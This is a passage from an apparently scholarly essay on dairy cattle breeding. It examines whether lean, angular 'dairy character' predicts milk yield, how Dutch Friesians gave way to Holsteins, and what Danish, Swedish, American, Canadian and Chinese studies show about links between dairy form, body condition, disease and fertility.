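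Atkeson's result is the best evidence in these early studies for the old belief about lean cows. It is still much weaker than what Gowen found for a week's milk, since a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only 13 percent of the variation. Atkeson and several earlier researchers thought classifiers should give dairy character more weight if type ratings were to reflect production. But every cow in the analysis already had a milk record, so her owner did not need a classifier to estimate her yield.

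### Full udders and known records

The classifiers scored these cows during or soon after the lactation whose yield Atkeson compared with the scores. They might have been influenced by a full udder or by knowing how much milk the cow was giving. Either would make conformation look like a better predictor than it was.

Shoesmith and Kaylor had already warned that the stage of lactation affected the marks for the udder and milk veins. Those marks predicted milk best in Gowen's Jersey study, so full udders may have helped the judges there. Full udders do not explain Atkeson's result, because the udder mark in that study had almost no correlation with milk.

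It is harder to rule out that the people scoring the cows knew their milk records. Neither Gowen nor Atkeson states whether they had seen them. A classifier who knew that a cow was milking heavily could easily have raised her mark for dairy character, which was supposed to show milking ability. The link between dairy character and milk was strongest in cows under three years old, which had the shortest production histories, and this counts against knowledge of the records as the main explanation. But an owner could still have told the classifier how a young cow was doing in her current lactation.

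A cow also grows thin because she is giving milk. *An Analysis of Sire-Son and Dam-Daughter Relationships for Type Traits* (Cassell, 1972) cites Wisconsin work by Hansen and colleagues in which marks for dairy character peaked in the third month of lactation, while other marks were higher at the beginning and end than in the middle. If sharp withers are partly a result of the milk a cow is already producing, they can correlate with yield and still be of little help in predicting it. A buyer can learn most from a cow's appearance while she is in milk, when the buyer could weigh the milk instead, and less from the appearance of a dry cow or a heifer, for which Barrows and Davis had thought it useful.

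Farmers' decisions can also link looks with yield. Curtis and Rennie, in a 1961 study of 3,270 Canadian Jerseys that Atkeson reviews, found that cows graded Excellent averaged 9,334 pounds of milk and those graded Fair averaged 7,594. They thought good dairymen gave their better-looking cows better feed and care, which would exaggerate the effect of appearance. Only 45 percent of the Fair cows had production records, compared with 87 percent of the Excellent ones. Copeland had pointed out twenty years earlier that owners often sold low-graded cows around the time of classification, before the cows finished a lactation. Copeland also noted that yields varied more within each grade than between grades.

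The same objections apply to a claim that breeders still hear. Holstein Association USA's *A Million Reasons Why Conformation Matters* divides first-lactation cows into quarters by final score and reports a clear relationship between good conformation and economically important traits. But owners know their cows' scores and may treat the high-scoring ones better. Most of the score also comes from traits other than leanness, so a difference between the top and bottom quarters does not show that leanness caused it.

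### When milk records made the look redundant

Even a weak guide to yield was useful to most farmers in the early twentieth century, because they had no milk records. As late as 1935, such records covered only about 2 percent of American dairy cows, according to a timeline by USDA, the federal agriculture department. Choosing a bull was even harder, because a farmer had to do it years before any of the bull's daughters came into the herd.

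In 1936 the department published its first national evaluations of bulls, which compared the milk yields of a bull's daughters with those of their mothers. The mothers had milked in earlier years, so better feeding since then could make a bull look better than he was. In 1962 the department switched to comparing daughters with their herdmates, which let breeders choose a bull on a fairly direct estimate of his genetic effect on milk yield.

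Appearance could add little to predictions of milk yield. Later American studies estimated the genetic correlation between dairy form and milk yield at about 0.5. Squaring that gives 0.25, so even a breeder who knew a bull's inherited dairy form perfectly, which nobody does in practice, would account for only a quarter of the genetic variation in yield.

If dairy character and milk yield each have a heritability of 0.25, a cow's own milk record accounts for 25 percent of the inherited differences in milk, and her dairy character mark accounts for a quarter as much, about 6 percent. For a bull, the errors in single records average out over his daughters. At this heritability, *n* daughters' milk records account for *n* ÷ (*n* + 15) of the inherited differences, so 50 daughters' records account for 50 ÷ 65, or 77 percent. Their dairy character marks again account for a quarter as much. The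 rows for both measures together use the best possible weighting and Atkeson's correlation of 0.36 between a cow's mark and her milk yield.

| What the breeder knows | Share of inherited differences in milk accounted for |
|---|---|
| A cow's dairy character mark | 6% |
| Her milk record | 25% |
| Both | 26% |
| Dairy character marks of a bull's 50 daughters | 19% |
| Milk records of the same 50 daughters | 77% |
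| Both | 77% |

The example is invented, but it fits what breeding researchers of the time found. Harvey and Lush calculated in 1952 that selecting Jerseys on type alone would raise production as much in six to ten generations as selecting on production would in one. A study of Ayrshires by Butcher and colleagues, reviewed by Cassell, found that selecting on final type score was 2 percent as effective at raising milk fat as selecting on a single fat record.

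If milk yield and dairy form share a quarter of their genetic variation, the other three-quarters of the variation in dairy form is unrelated to milk yield. A breeder who already has good milk evaluations but gives extra credit for an angular look is therefore selecting mostly for the look itself.

Atkeson cites a 1961 calculation by Bayley and colleagues that treating one grade of type as equal in importance to 2,500 pounds of milk would slow genetic progress in yield by 28 percent. Bayley's group suggested using dairy character to supplement production records rather than replace them. That makes sense for a cow with no record or a poor one, but judging by the table, it adds little for other cows.

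### The descriptive system of 1967

By January 1967, when the Holstein association changed its classification programme, few researchers expected type scores to predict which cows would milk best. Cassell, who studied the new records at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, wrote that accurate information was available on production but reliable information on type was harder to get.

The new programme, Descriptive Type Classification, kept the final score and the four main marks. It added codes for twelve features, from stature and feet to teat placement, and a miscellaneous code for faults such as weak pasterns. It was meant to serve both breeders who cared mainly about type and dairymen who wanted to know about functional features.

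For most features, the codes described a good form, an acceptable one and several faults. For hind legs, code 1 meant strong, clean bone with a flat thigh, 3 meant sickled or close at the hock, 4 meant bone "too light or refined" and 5 meant too straight. The codes could therefore show that a feature was too extreme in either direction, which the mark for dairy character could not. The twelve features did not include angularity or fatness.

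By September 1971, the association had gathered more than 750,000 classifications under the system. Miller and colleagues used such records to study what could be learned about a bull from his daughters' type. Cassell reports their 1971 finding that the daughters' average type was nearly independent of their average milk yield. All the type information together accounted for only 8.1 percent of the variation in bulls' breeding values for milk. Udder traits were the most useful, both for production and for predicting which cows would stay in the herd. In 1992, Short and Lawlor examined how long angular cows lasted.

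There were still reasons to record type. Atkeson lists the sale value of good-looking cattle, the convenience of milking a well-shaped udder and the owner's pleasure in a handsome cow. In another study from 1971, Cassell and colleagues found that breeders choosing the fathers of future artificial-insemination bulls had emphasized type at least as much as milk production.

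## The sturdier Dutch Friesian and its replacement by the Holstein

The American Holstein descends largely from about 7,500 Dutch cattle that the United States and Canada imported in the late nineteenth century. American breeders kept selecting for milk and a lean dairy build, while Dutch breeders bred the same black-and-white cattle to be shorter, heavier and rounder. In *Breeding Without Mendelism*, a history of Dutch cattle breeding from 1900 to 1950, Theunissen (2008) traces the Dutch change to a fear that cows bred only for milk were unhealthy.

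### Gaunt cows and tuberculosis

In 1900 the Friesians of the northern and western clay provinces were big, leggy, sharp-backed and narrow-chested. A British commentator called them "all milk, skin and bone". Apart from the narrow chest, they looked much like the cow described on the American score cards.

From the 1890s, farmers with small mixed holdings on the sandy soils of the south and east began to keep Friesians too. They had poorer feed and less time for each animal. Advisers warned that Friesians grew weedy there and after a few generations gave no more milk than local cattle. Iman van den Bosch, an inspector for the national herd book (the register of pedigree cattle), thought the cause was breeding for production alone, which had damaged the cows' constitution, or general hardiness. Experts at the veterinary college in Utrecht and the agricultural college in Wageningen agreed,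 and a government report gave a similar warning.

The belief that Friesians easily caught bovine tuberculosis did the most harm to their reputation. A German visitor to a national show remarked that even people who saw nothing suspicious in the cows' build would notice the constant coughing in their stables. Belgian buyers complained that the animals often caught the disease. Veterinarians compared the fine-skinned dairy type with the "habitus phthisicus", the frail, almost translucent look they associated with tuberculosis in people.

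This evidence consisted of impressions and an analogy. In *Een mooie koe is een goede koe* ("A beautiful cow is a good cow", 2008), Theunissen notes that even in 1941 no research had supported or refuted a link between build and constitution. What buyers saw had other possible explanations. Cattle that moved from clay to sandy soil also got worse feed and care. Tuberculosis makes cattle waste away, so some cows may have been gaunt because they were infected. A region with many infected herds would also sell many infected animals, whatever their shape.

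### From Dirk 4 to Adema 197

Some farmers on the sandy soils turned to the stockier red-and-white cattle of the river valleys. Others bought a heavy black-and-white type from the village of Hoornaar in South Holland. The type's most famous bull, Dirk 4, was the model sire for the lighter soils from the mid-1910s until well into the 1920s. E. van Muilwijk, a farming journalist who promoted the type, warned against the "effeminate aristocrats" of Friesland, whose offspring would be spiky and prone to tuberculosis. Supporters of the Hoornaar cattle admitted that they gave less milk but accepted this for the sake of a healthy breed. Dirk 4's line lost favour in the 1930s, probably in part because its yields had become worse than mediocre.

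By then the breeders in Friesland had changed their own cattle. Their bull Adema 197, born in 1934 to a brother and sister, was broad, deep and flat-backed, with shorter legs than the Friesians of 1900, but he kept their supple skin and elegant lines. His daughters gave a "satisfactory" amount of milk with a high butterfat content, which mattered because creameries paid by butterfat. He became the founding sire of what breeders called the modern Friesian, and by the 1950s nearly all the breed's pedigree bulls descended from him.

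Friesland's farmers also fought tuberculosis directly, helping to set up the country's first provincial animal health service in 1919. In 1950 their black-and-white cattle were the first to be officially free of the disease, and the other provinces followed by the mid-1950s. Because the health campaign overlapped with the change to a sturdier build, the decline of tuberculosis is not evidence that sturdier cows resisted it better.

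### Beauty and the export trade

Breeders prized what they called "nobility", a term from horse breeding for a beauty that only connoisseurs could fully appreciate. They argued that it was a sign of the extra soundness breeding stock needed. It also made money, because a cow's placing at shows and her herd-book score directly affected her price, and foreign buyers came for handsome, uniform cattle. The secretary of the British Friesian Cattle Society wrote that in Holland "high milk yields [are] not sought". One bull, Adema 584, went to France for 250,000 guilders, according to Booij's *Hoe zich vijftig jaar geleden een revolutie voltrok* ("How a revolution took place fifty years ago", 2021), an article in a Dutch cattle-breeding magazine.

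Buyers' tastes could also make breeders reject good cows for trivial reasons. In the 1920s the Friesian herd book refused animals with coloured spots low on their legs, because buyers took the spots as a sign of crossing with British Shorthorns. Scientists protested for years that the spots had nothing to do with milk. One breeder conceded that the scientists might be right, but said customers abroad would not accept an animal with such spots as purebred.

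In 1941 the geneticist Arend Hagedoorn accused breeders of selling farmers beautiful bulls that did nothing for their herds' production. Theunissen doubts that breeders could have deceived their customers for so long, since the buyers were dairymen too. Both groups shared an ideal of *kreas* ("neat" or "decent") farming, which put a balanced farm and a durable herd ahead of maximum yield. They saw a sturdy, handsome cow as a sign that her owner farmed well.

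Theunissen reports that Hagedoorn also made a logical argument against selecting on looks. If good looks and high yields go together, a breeder who selects on yield alone will get both, and if they don't, selecting on looks produces useless cows. The argument works only if milk is all that a farmer wants. Most of Hagedoorn's opponents now claimed that beautiful cows were healthier and lived longer, and no longer that they gave more milk. They could have tested this claim only with records of disease and lifespan.

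Wieger de Jong, then chief inspector of the national herd book and later a professor at Wageningen, saw this gap. He asked whether short legs were really stronger and whether a weedy frame shortened a cow's life, and said that only comparative studies could answer. In 1943 he had data on milk, at least, and showed that the inspectors' overall conformation scores had no correlation with yield. Of the scores for individual body parts, only the udder's correlated with yield. Atkeson's Michigan study later found almost as weak a link for overall scores, so neither country's overall score was much use for finding good milkers, although their ideals were nearly opposite.

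De Jong also explained why the breed was shrinking. Judges and inspectors decided a bull's future while he was young, and they preferred animals that had already filled out. Small bulls mature early, while large ones still look gawky at that age. Small bulls therefore won the prizes and sired the next generation, so the breed lost height.

### The case for Holsteins

By the late 1940s, scientists complained that Dutch milk yields had hardly risen in 10 to 15 years. They wanted breeders to judge bulls by their daughters' milk, which had been impractical because few farmers had more than ten cows and most bulls were slaughtered before their daughters gave milk. Artificial insemination, introduced in the 1940s, let breeders test a young bull on hundreds of cows. The original reasons for a hardier cow were also disappearing. Tuberculosis was gone, and with artificial fertiliser even farms on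 sandy soil could feed high-yielding cattle.

Farmers also needed more milk from each cow because, as Booij describes, herds grew to about 40 cows by 1970 while milk prices and margins lagged behind. Several groups of inspectors, herd-book officials and breeders went to see North American Holsteins and judged them too extremely bred for milk, too big, too sharp and too narrow to be suitable. They also objected that Dutch farmers still earned a fair part of their income from meat, that Holstein milk was too thin for butter and cheese, and that Americans kept their cows indoors all year on maize and concentrates. Booij thinks their main motive was fear of losing the market for Friesian breeding stock. He does not list tuberculosis, the original argument against sharp, narrow cows, among their objections.

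Dutch farmers began using Holstein bulls around 1970. Wijnand Pon, a young farmer who had joined one of the study tours and come home impressed by the udders, won the right to import Canadian semen in 1971. Sales took off some years later, when Pon opened a barn where farmers could see Canadian-bred cows. When an insemination association in the south-west brought over four Holstein bulls, the herd book at first refused to register them because their conformation was not good enough. One of the four, Bill, was the most widely used bull in the country in 1978. Imports of Holstein semen peaked at about a million doses in 1982 and 1983, and Holsteins now make up about 95 percent of Dutch dairy cows, according to a breeder whom Booij quotes.

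Historians disagree about how far economics explains the switch. *De Fries-Hollandse zwartbonte in de twintigste eeuw* (2012) disputes the usual view that economic pressure made it inevitable, and also gives weight to trade, government policy, and breeders' tastes and ideas of responsible farming. The timing supports this broader explanation. Theunissen points out in *The 'Holsteinisation' of the Dutch dairy cattle breeds* (2006) that the switch began long before Wageningen researchers had the final results of their comparison of the breeds.

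Average yield in recorded Dutch herds rose from about 4,000 kg in the late 1960s to about 8,000 kg in the late 1990s. Theunissen credits testing bulls on their daughters and the move to Holsteins. Changes in feeding probably helped too. Booij reports a rise of nearly 2,000 litres per cow between 1970 and 1980, before semen imports peaked and before most daughters of the popular Holstein bulls of the late 1970s were producing milk.

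### A test on Polish farms

A trial in Poland, coordinated by the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a fairer comparison because cows of different origins shared the same farms. Between 1974 and 1976, state farms inseminated 33,699 Polish black-and-white cows with semen from 388 young bulls from ten countries. *Comparison of Ten Friesian Strains in Poland for Yield Traits* (Zarnecki, Jamrozik and Norman, 1991) followed the daughters through three lactations. The table shows five of the ten groups. The adjusted difference accounts for herd, season, age and the culling of poor milkers.

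| Father's country | Milk, first lactation | Adjusted difference from Dutch group | Fat content | Fat yield | Culled between first and third lactation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,955 kg | +866 kg | 3.86% | 152.6 kg | 37% |
| Canada | 3,821 kg | +731 kg | 3.90% | 148.9 kg | 37% |
| New Zealand | 3,705 kg | +560 kg | 4.04% | 149.6 kg | 42% |
| Netherlands | 3,461 kg | 0 | 3.98% | 139.0 kg | 52% |
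| Poland | 3,464 kg | −136 kg | 3.96% | 137.4 kg | 53% |

All these cows had Polish mothers, so the table shows only half of the genetic difference between the fathers' breeds. If crossing itself had no effect, pure American Holsteins would have produced about 2 × 866 = 1,732 kg more milk than pure Dutch Friesians under the same conditions. The Dutch were right that Holstein milk was thinner, but the American group gave so much more milk that it still produced more fat.

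The feed was poor and the winters were severe, and the Dutch experts of 1900 would have expected the specialised dairy type to fail in these conditions. Korver also found, in the Dutch feeding trial *Feed intake and production in dairy breeds dependent on the ration*, that Holsteins ate 4 to 5 percent more roughage than the Dutch cows, though the difference was clear only late in lactation. Holsteins could evidently eat bulky feed, even if American farmers relied heavily on concentrates.

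The sturdier cows did not last longer in Poland either. *Lifetime yield and herd life for crosses of Friesian strains in Poland* (1997) covers 7,353 cows over up to nine lactations. The American, Canadian, New Zealand and Israeli groups did best on measures of longevity, and the Dutch, Danish and Polish groups did worst. This is evidence against the claim that a robust build is an advantage in the long run. But farmers cull cows for low yield as well as for illness, so the Dutch crosses may have been culled early because they gave less milk. These figures don't show which group was healthier.

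### Thinner cows after the switch

Dutch classifiers later scored cows' body condition on a scale from 1 (emaciated) to 9 (obese). *Genetic analysis of body condition score* (Koenen, Veerkamp and colleagues, 2001) analysed their scores for 108,809 Holsteins and 26,208 Red-and-Whites in their first lactation. The Holsteins averaged 4.50 and the Red-and-Whites 4.94, and condition fell as the share of Holstein genes rose. The gap between Holsteins and the old dual-purpose cattle was probably wider, because red-and-white breeders had been crossing their cows with red Holsteins since the 1970s or 1980s.

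Both breeds scored about 5.6 just after calving and were thinnest around the eleventh week. By the end of the lactation the Red-and-Whites had returned to their starting score, while the Holsteins were still about 0.8 points below theirs. Under the American score card, a cow should have regained her flesh by then, and the average Dutch Holstein in her first lactation had not fully done so. Classifiers scored each cow only once, so these curves combine scores from different cows at different stages.

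Heritability was between 0.24 and 0.38, so breeding could readily change condition. It is much harder to tell whether selection for milk or for dairy type had made Holsteins thin. According to Wageningen University & Research's *Genetic changes in the Dutch black and white cattle*, American breeders had selected mainly for these two traits for a century, so Dutch farmers who bought Holstein semen got the results of both. Cows selected only for milk would probably have become thinner too, as the line bred for yield in Dechow's example did, and American judges may have added to the effect by preferring lean cows. Comparing breeds cannot separate the two causes. That would require comparing cows of the same breed that differ in build but not in yield, which Dechow and others approximated by adjusting American records for milk yield.

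In the early 2000s, some Dutch farmers who wanted a sturdier cow again began crossing their Holsteins with Fleckvieh and Montbéliarde bulls, hoping for more meat, better health and greater disease resistance. According to Booij, such crosses never made up much more than 10 percent of inseminations.

The Dutch experience also suggests that judging cows by eye need not make them thinner. For decades Dutch judges rewarded broad backs and well-covered frames, and the herd book at first turned away Holstein bulls that farmers badly wanted. Farmers got less milk as a result, and nobody had kept the records that could show whether their cows were healthier.

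## Danish and Swedish disease records

Scandinavian countries had the kind of disease records that the Dutch argument lacked. Only vets may treat sick cows there, and they enter every treatment in a national database (Donnelly, Hazel and colleagues, 2023, *Genetic selection for reduced health treatment costs in Holstein cows*), so geneticists can compare how often the daughters of different bulls need treatment.

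Few other countries could do this. American farmers choose whether to record disease, and Dechow notes that the United States had no central system for collecting such records. Rogers and colleagues (1998) wrote that most countries could not breed directly against mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, because they lacked accurate and standardised records. In its guidelines on *Functional traits Dairy cattle health*, ICAR, the international body for livestock recording standards, also described experience outside Scandinavia as limited. American researchers later gathered disease records from farmers' herd-management software. Zwald, Weigel and colleagues (2004), in *Genetic selection for health traits using producer-recorded data*, had records for 161,622 cows in 646 herds, but these dated from 2001 to 2003, after the first Scandinavian results on dairy form were published.

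### Bulls with daughters on both sides of the Atlantic

In *Genetic correlations among protein yield, productive life, and type traits*, Rogers and colleagues (1999) combined American scores for dairy form with Danish and Swedish disease records. They could do this because farmers in all three countries had used some of the same bulls. They found 88 bulls with American type evaluations and Danish disease evaluations, and 83 with American type evaluations and Swedish disease evaluations. The Danish evaluations covered three lactations and had separate figures for reproductive, foot and leg, and metabolic and digestive diseases. The Swedish evaluations covered all diseases except mastitis, in the first lactation only.

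Because the bulls had daughters in both the United States and Denmark, no cow needed both an appearance score and a disease record. If a bull's American daughters were unusually angular and his Danish daughters were ill unusually often, the two groups shared only their father's genes. They lived on different farms, and the American classifiers never saw the Danish cows.

Errors in the evaluations weaken the correlation between them. Geneticists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two evaluations' average reliabilities. An evaluation's reliability is the share of the true genetic differences between bulls that it captures. If the average reliabilities were 0.8 for type and 0.7 for disease, a correlation of 0.30 would become 0.30 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.40.

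Most type traits had correlations with disease of around zero. Dairy form was the exception, with correlations from −0.34 to −0.73. Because the Scandinavian evaluations gave higher figures to bulls with healthier daughters, the negative correlations mean that higher dairy form scores were associated with more disease. The results for the other traits make it less likely that the method itself produced this link, since it would probably have produced similar links for stature or the udder.

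Milk yield could still explain the result, because bulls that transmit high yield tend to transmit both an angular build and more disease. Rogers and colleagues therefore removed the part of each evaluation that a bull's milk evaluation could predict, and correlated the remainders. These correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.53. At −0.10, dairy form added almost nothing to the milk evaluation as a predictor of disease, but at −0.53, bulls of equal merit for milk still differed considerably in their daughters' health, depending on how angular those daughters were.

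### A larger study within Denmark

Danish classifiers score their own trait, dairy character. Hansen, Lund and colleagues (2002) used these scores in *Genetic parameters of dairy character, protein yield, clinical mastitis, and other diseases*, so they did not have to rely on the few bulls with American daughters. They had records for 934,639 first-lactation Holsteins, and classifiers had scored 101,853 of them for dairy character.

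The genetic correlation between dairy character and diseases other than mastitis was 0.41, where a positive figure means more disease. Adjusting for protein yield lowered it only to 0.39, so yield explained almost none of the link. The correlation with mastitis was much weaker, at 0.13 after the same adjustment. Hansen and colleagues advised breeders to give dairy character a negative weight, which would mean selecting against the look that show judges rewarded.

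Squaring 0.39 gives 0.15, so dairy character accounts for about 15 percent of the inherited differences in these diseases. Suppose that vets treat 20 of every 100 young cows in a hypothetical herd and that the heritability is 0.02. The variance of a trait that a cow either has or lacks is the share of cows with it times the share without it, or 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The inherited part is 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032, and its square root, the genetic standard deviation, is about 0.057, or 5.7 cows in 100. If breeders raise dairy character by one genetic standard deviation, the expected rise in disease is 0.39 × 5.7, or about 2 cows in 100. A farmer would hardly notice that, but the increases would add up if breeders favoured angular cows for many generations.

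### Leanness, fat reserves and feet

By the time Dechow repeated the comparison of shared bulls, American classifiers had begun to score body condition, so Dechow could ask whether angular cows were ill more often because they were thin. Ninety-nine bulls had daughters in both countries, and 71 of them had reliable enough evaluations for the first lactation. Dechow also had veterinary treatment records for 5,872 American cows from herds that were helping a breeding company test young bulls.

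The table shows the genetic correlations. A positive figure means the trait is associated with more disease, and an asterisk marks results unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Disease | Records | Dairy form | Body condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic and digestive | Danish, first lactation | 0.40* | −0.36* |
| Foot and leg | Danish, first lactation | 0.44* | −0.09 |
| Reproductive | Danish, first lactation | 0.13 | 0.16 |
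| Metabolic | American | 0.71* | −0.78* |
| Displaced abomasum | American | 0.52* | −0.72* |
| Foot | American | 0.21 | No estimate |
| Mastitis | American | −0.03 | 0.14 |

The metabolic diseases here include displaced abomasum, in which the cow's fourth stomach shifts out of position. The American correlations for these diseases are high but imprecise. Only about 3 percent of the cows, roughly 175 animals, had a metabolic disease on record, and the standard errors of the genetic correlations averaged 0.31.

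In the Danish data, the correlation between dairy form and foot and leg disease was the steadiest, staying between 0.43 and 0.45 in all three lactations. The correlation with metabolic and digestive disease fell to 0.15 in the second lactation and 0.17 in the third. Estimates for reproductive disease differed widely between studies. Rogers and colleagues had found correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 in magnitude between dairy form and Danish reproductive disease, while Dechow's were between 0.13 and 0.16.

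If thinness fully explained the link between dairy form and disease, the link would disappear among bulls whose daughters are equally fat. When Dechow adjusted for body condition, the correlation between the bulls' evaluations for dairy form and for Danish metabolic disease in the first lactation fell from 0.30 to 0.20, and the remaining correlation could be due to chance. (These figures are lower than those in the table because Dechow did not correct them for reliability.) The correlation with foot and leg disease barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.35. Dechow concluded that lack of fat might be the main reason for the metabolic disease but not for the foot and leg disease.

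The shape of the legs may account for some of the foot trouble. Bulls whose daughters scored high for dairy form also tended to have daughters with more bend at the hock and a lower foot angle. The adjustment may also have missed some differences in fatness. Scorers judge condition mainly around the pelvis, while dairy form may also reflect fat over the ribs and front of the body. American classifiers were new to scoring condition and may have done it less accurately.

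Danish researchers Lassen, Hansen and colleagues (2003) examined the same traits in *Genetic Relationship Between Body Condition Score, Dairy Character, Mastitis, and Diseases*. They found a genetic correlation of −0.16 between body condition and mastitis in the first 50 days after calving. Thinner cows had slightly more mastitis, but with a standard error of 0.09 the result could be due to chance. They also reported that both very fat and very thin cows run a greater risk of disease early in lactation. A single correlation does not show such a pattern because it measures only a straight-line trend.

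Their companion paper, *Genetic Analysis of Body Condition Score in First-Parity Danish Holstein Cows*, used 28,948 condition scores from 3,894 herds. Classifiers scored each cow only once, so the scores show how thin she was that day but not how much flesh she had lost since calving.

Canadian geneticists had repeated condition scores for many cows, averaging two or three each, from Quebec herds whose owners recorded disease themselves. They followed young Holsteins through their first lactation and counted displaced abomasum, milk fever (a shortage of calcium in the blood) and ketosis as metabolic disease. The genetic correlation between condition and these diseases averaged −0.44 and stayed between −0.40 and −0.45 throughout the lactation. Among cows that averaged 2.0 or less on the five-point scale in the first 100 days of lactation, 8.0 percent had a metabolic disease, compared with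 3.8 percent of the others. These results point in the same direction as Dechow's, though the Canadians did not score dairy form in this study.

Their result for mastitis is less convincing. The genetic correlation was −0.73, much stronger than Lassen's, and the researchers thought their statistical model might be the reason. Yet the thinnest cows had slightly less mastitis than the others, 8.5 percent compared with 10.4 percent.

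### Weaknesses in the evidence

Chance is a serious problem for the comparisons of shared bulls. With 71 bulls, a correlation of 0.33 between two sets of evaluations could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Dechow's results are also not fully independent of the earlier ones, because Rogers supervised the dissertation and some of the same bulls probably appear in both studies. Dechow also noted that these bulls were highly selected and used worldwide, so the links among them may differ from those in the whole breed. The study by Hansen and colleagues is the best answer to these objections because it covered so many Danish cows.

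The low heritability of disease makes each bull's evaluation less certain. For a disease with a heritability of 0.04, the records of *n* daughters account for *n* ÷ (*n* + 99) of the inherited differences between bulls. Fifty daughters account for 34 percent, compared with 77 percent in the earlier example for milk. A bull needs about 330 daughters to reach 77 percent for disease. Dechow accepted disease evaluations with a reliability as low as 0.33. The correction for reliability offsets the average weakening of the correlations, but it can't remove the uncertainty.

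Heritability also depends on how well people record disease. Rogers and colleagues thought the true heritability of mastitis was probably 0.10 or higher where records were accurate, consistent and complete.

A national database of treatments misses any sick cow whose owner does not call the vet. Some farmers call at the first sign of illness, and others wait to see whether the cow recovers. Comparing cows within the same herd removes most of this difference. But a farmer may call sooner for a favourite, and if favourites tend to be angular, angular cows would have more treatments on record without being ill more often.

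Two of the Danish results count against this explanation. If farmers were more attentive to high-yielding cows, adjusting for protein yield should have weakened the link between dairy character and disease, but it barely did. If they were more attentive to good-looking cows, dairy character should have correlated about equally with every disease that vets treat, but its correlation with mastitis was only a third as strong as its correlation with other diseases. The second argument is not conclusive, because farmers might use more discretion with lameness than with a swollen udder.

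Disease can also make a cow thin. A bull whose daughters easily fall ill would then have thin daughters, and geneticists would find a correlation between thinness and disease even if thinness did no harm. American classifiers may leave a cow unscored if she has not yet recovered from calving, which should exclude some of the sickest animals. In the Canadian study, nearly all the recorded illnesses came before the late-lactation scores, and the researchers acknowledged that those scores might show the effect of disease on body condition.

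Later American work by Donnelly and colleagues did not find the link. They followed eight well-managed Minnesota herds from 2008 to 2015, assigned a fixed cost to each of 14 kinds of treatment, and totaled the costs for 2,214 cows in their first lactation. The genetic correlation between dairy form and total health cost was −0.23 (standard error 0.18), which would mean that more angular cows cost less to treat, but it was not statistically significant. The cows' own scores had a tiny but significant correlation of 0.05 with cost, in the opposite direction.

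Donnelly and colleagues contrasted this with a genetic correlation of 0.85 between dairy form and all diseases combined, from the 2004 version of Dechow's work. They suggested that their own study had missed a true link because evaluators scored each cow only once, about a month after calving, when the cows varied little. This can only be part of the answer, because dairy form had a heritability of 0.28 in these herds, so the scores did pick up inherited differences. The usual margin of error around −0.23 is also about −0.6 to 0.1, which excludes the Danish figure of 0.41.

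However, the two studies measured somewhat different things. Mastitis and hoof treatments made up 43 percent of the Minnesota costs, and metabolic disease only 15 percent. The herd owners also chose bulls from the top tenth of an economic index, so the most harmful gene combinations may have been rare. The Minnesota result is a reason to doubt that the link is equally strong in all herds, but it comes from far fewer cows than the Danish result.

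### High scores and less mastitis on a Chinese farm

A study from China seems at first to vindicate the classifiers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Body conformation traits in early-lactation associated with clinical mastitis and lameness*, scored 1,472 Holsteins on one farm about a month after calving and then collected disease records every week until the end of the lactation. Of the cows with total scores of 80 or more, 22.7 percent developed mastitis, compared with 37.5 percent of those below 80. (The headings in the paper's table give these figures the other way round, but its text and later calculations support this reading.)

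High-scoring cows had about half the odds of mastitis that the others had. The odds are the share of cows that get mastitis divided by the share that do not, which was 0.227 ÷ 0.773 = 0.29 for high-scoring cows and 0.375 ÷ 0.625 = 0.60 for the others. Lameness did not clearly differ between the groups, but only 32 cows went lame.

A cow's total score depends mostly on parts other than her ribs and withers, and the udder has a large weight. A well-attached udder with central teats touches less dirt when the cow lies down. Compared with other cows, those with the most central rear teats had 0.40 times the odds of mastitis, and those with firmly attached fore udders had 0.61 times the odds. Breeders can select for such udders without selecting for leanness.

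More angular cows also had less mastitis, with 0.68 times the odds. The result was barely statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues tested ten traits, so it could easily be due to chance. They also adjusted for body condition, which removed some of the effect of the thinness that may make angular cows ill. Even if the result is real, it concerns a disease that had only a weak genetic link with dairy character in Denmark and none in Dechow's American data.

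The Chinese study could not test the stronger links with metabolic disease. Zhang and colleagues chose only cows with no history of disease around calving, when most of these illnesses occur, and they recorded just 26 cases of digestive disease. They also compared individual cows rather than the daughters of different bulls, so their results don't show how breeding from high-scoring animals would affect the next generation.

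## Dairy form, thinness and fertility in American Holsteins

Few countries have disease records like Scandinavia's, but any herd that records calving dates has a rough measure of fertility. Pregnancy lasts about nine months, so a cow that takes 30 days longer to conceive has her next calf about 30 days later. Calving dates therefore let researchers study whether angular cows were slow to conceive, and they did so more than ten years before Rogers and colleagues linked dairy form with disease.

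### Early signs in Canada and Britain

Dadati, Kennedy and Burnside (1986) studied Canadian Holsteins that classifiers had scored between 1976 and 1983. Dechow, Rogers and colleagues (2004) cite two genetic correlations from that work in *Body Condition Scores and Dairy Form Evaluations as Indicators of Days Open*. Calving interval, the number of days from one calving to the next, had a correlation of 0.38 with dairy character and 0.43 with a similar score called dairyness. Cows that inherited a more angular look tended to go longer between calves.

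Pryce (2000), in *The genetic relationship between calving interval, body condition score and linear type*, found much the same in Britain. The study used type and condition records from 44,672 Holsteins in their first lactation, along with 19,042 calving intervals. The genetic correlation with calving interval was 0.47 for angularity and −0.49 for body condition. Condition one month after calving was most strongly linked to calving interval, as expected if the energy shortage of early lactation delays the next pregnancy.

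Milk, fat and protein yields had even higher correlations with calving interval, between 0.56 and 0.61. Heavy milking could therefore help explain why angular cows conceived late. In a 2002 study by Pryce's group, adjusting for milk yield cut the correlation between body condition and calving interval from −0.48 to −0.22, so about half of the link remained among cows of equal yield.

### Scores and calving dates for 159,700 cows

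American researchers could not repeat the British work until they had condition scores from classifiers. Dechow excluded ten of the 29 classifiers for repeating the same scores too often. The limit came from 10,000 random scores, generated with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 6 and grouped into five-point ranges. The fullest range held 30.1 percent of them. An eleventh classifier was excluded because of a genetic correlation of only 0.75 with the rest, compared with more than 0.90 for each of the 17 others Dechow could test.

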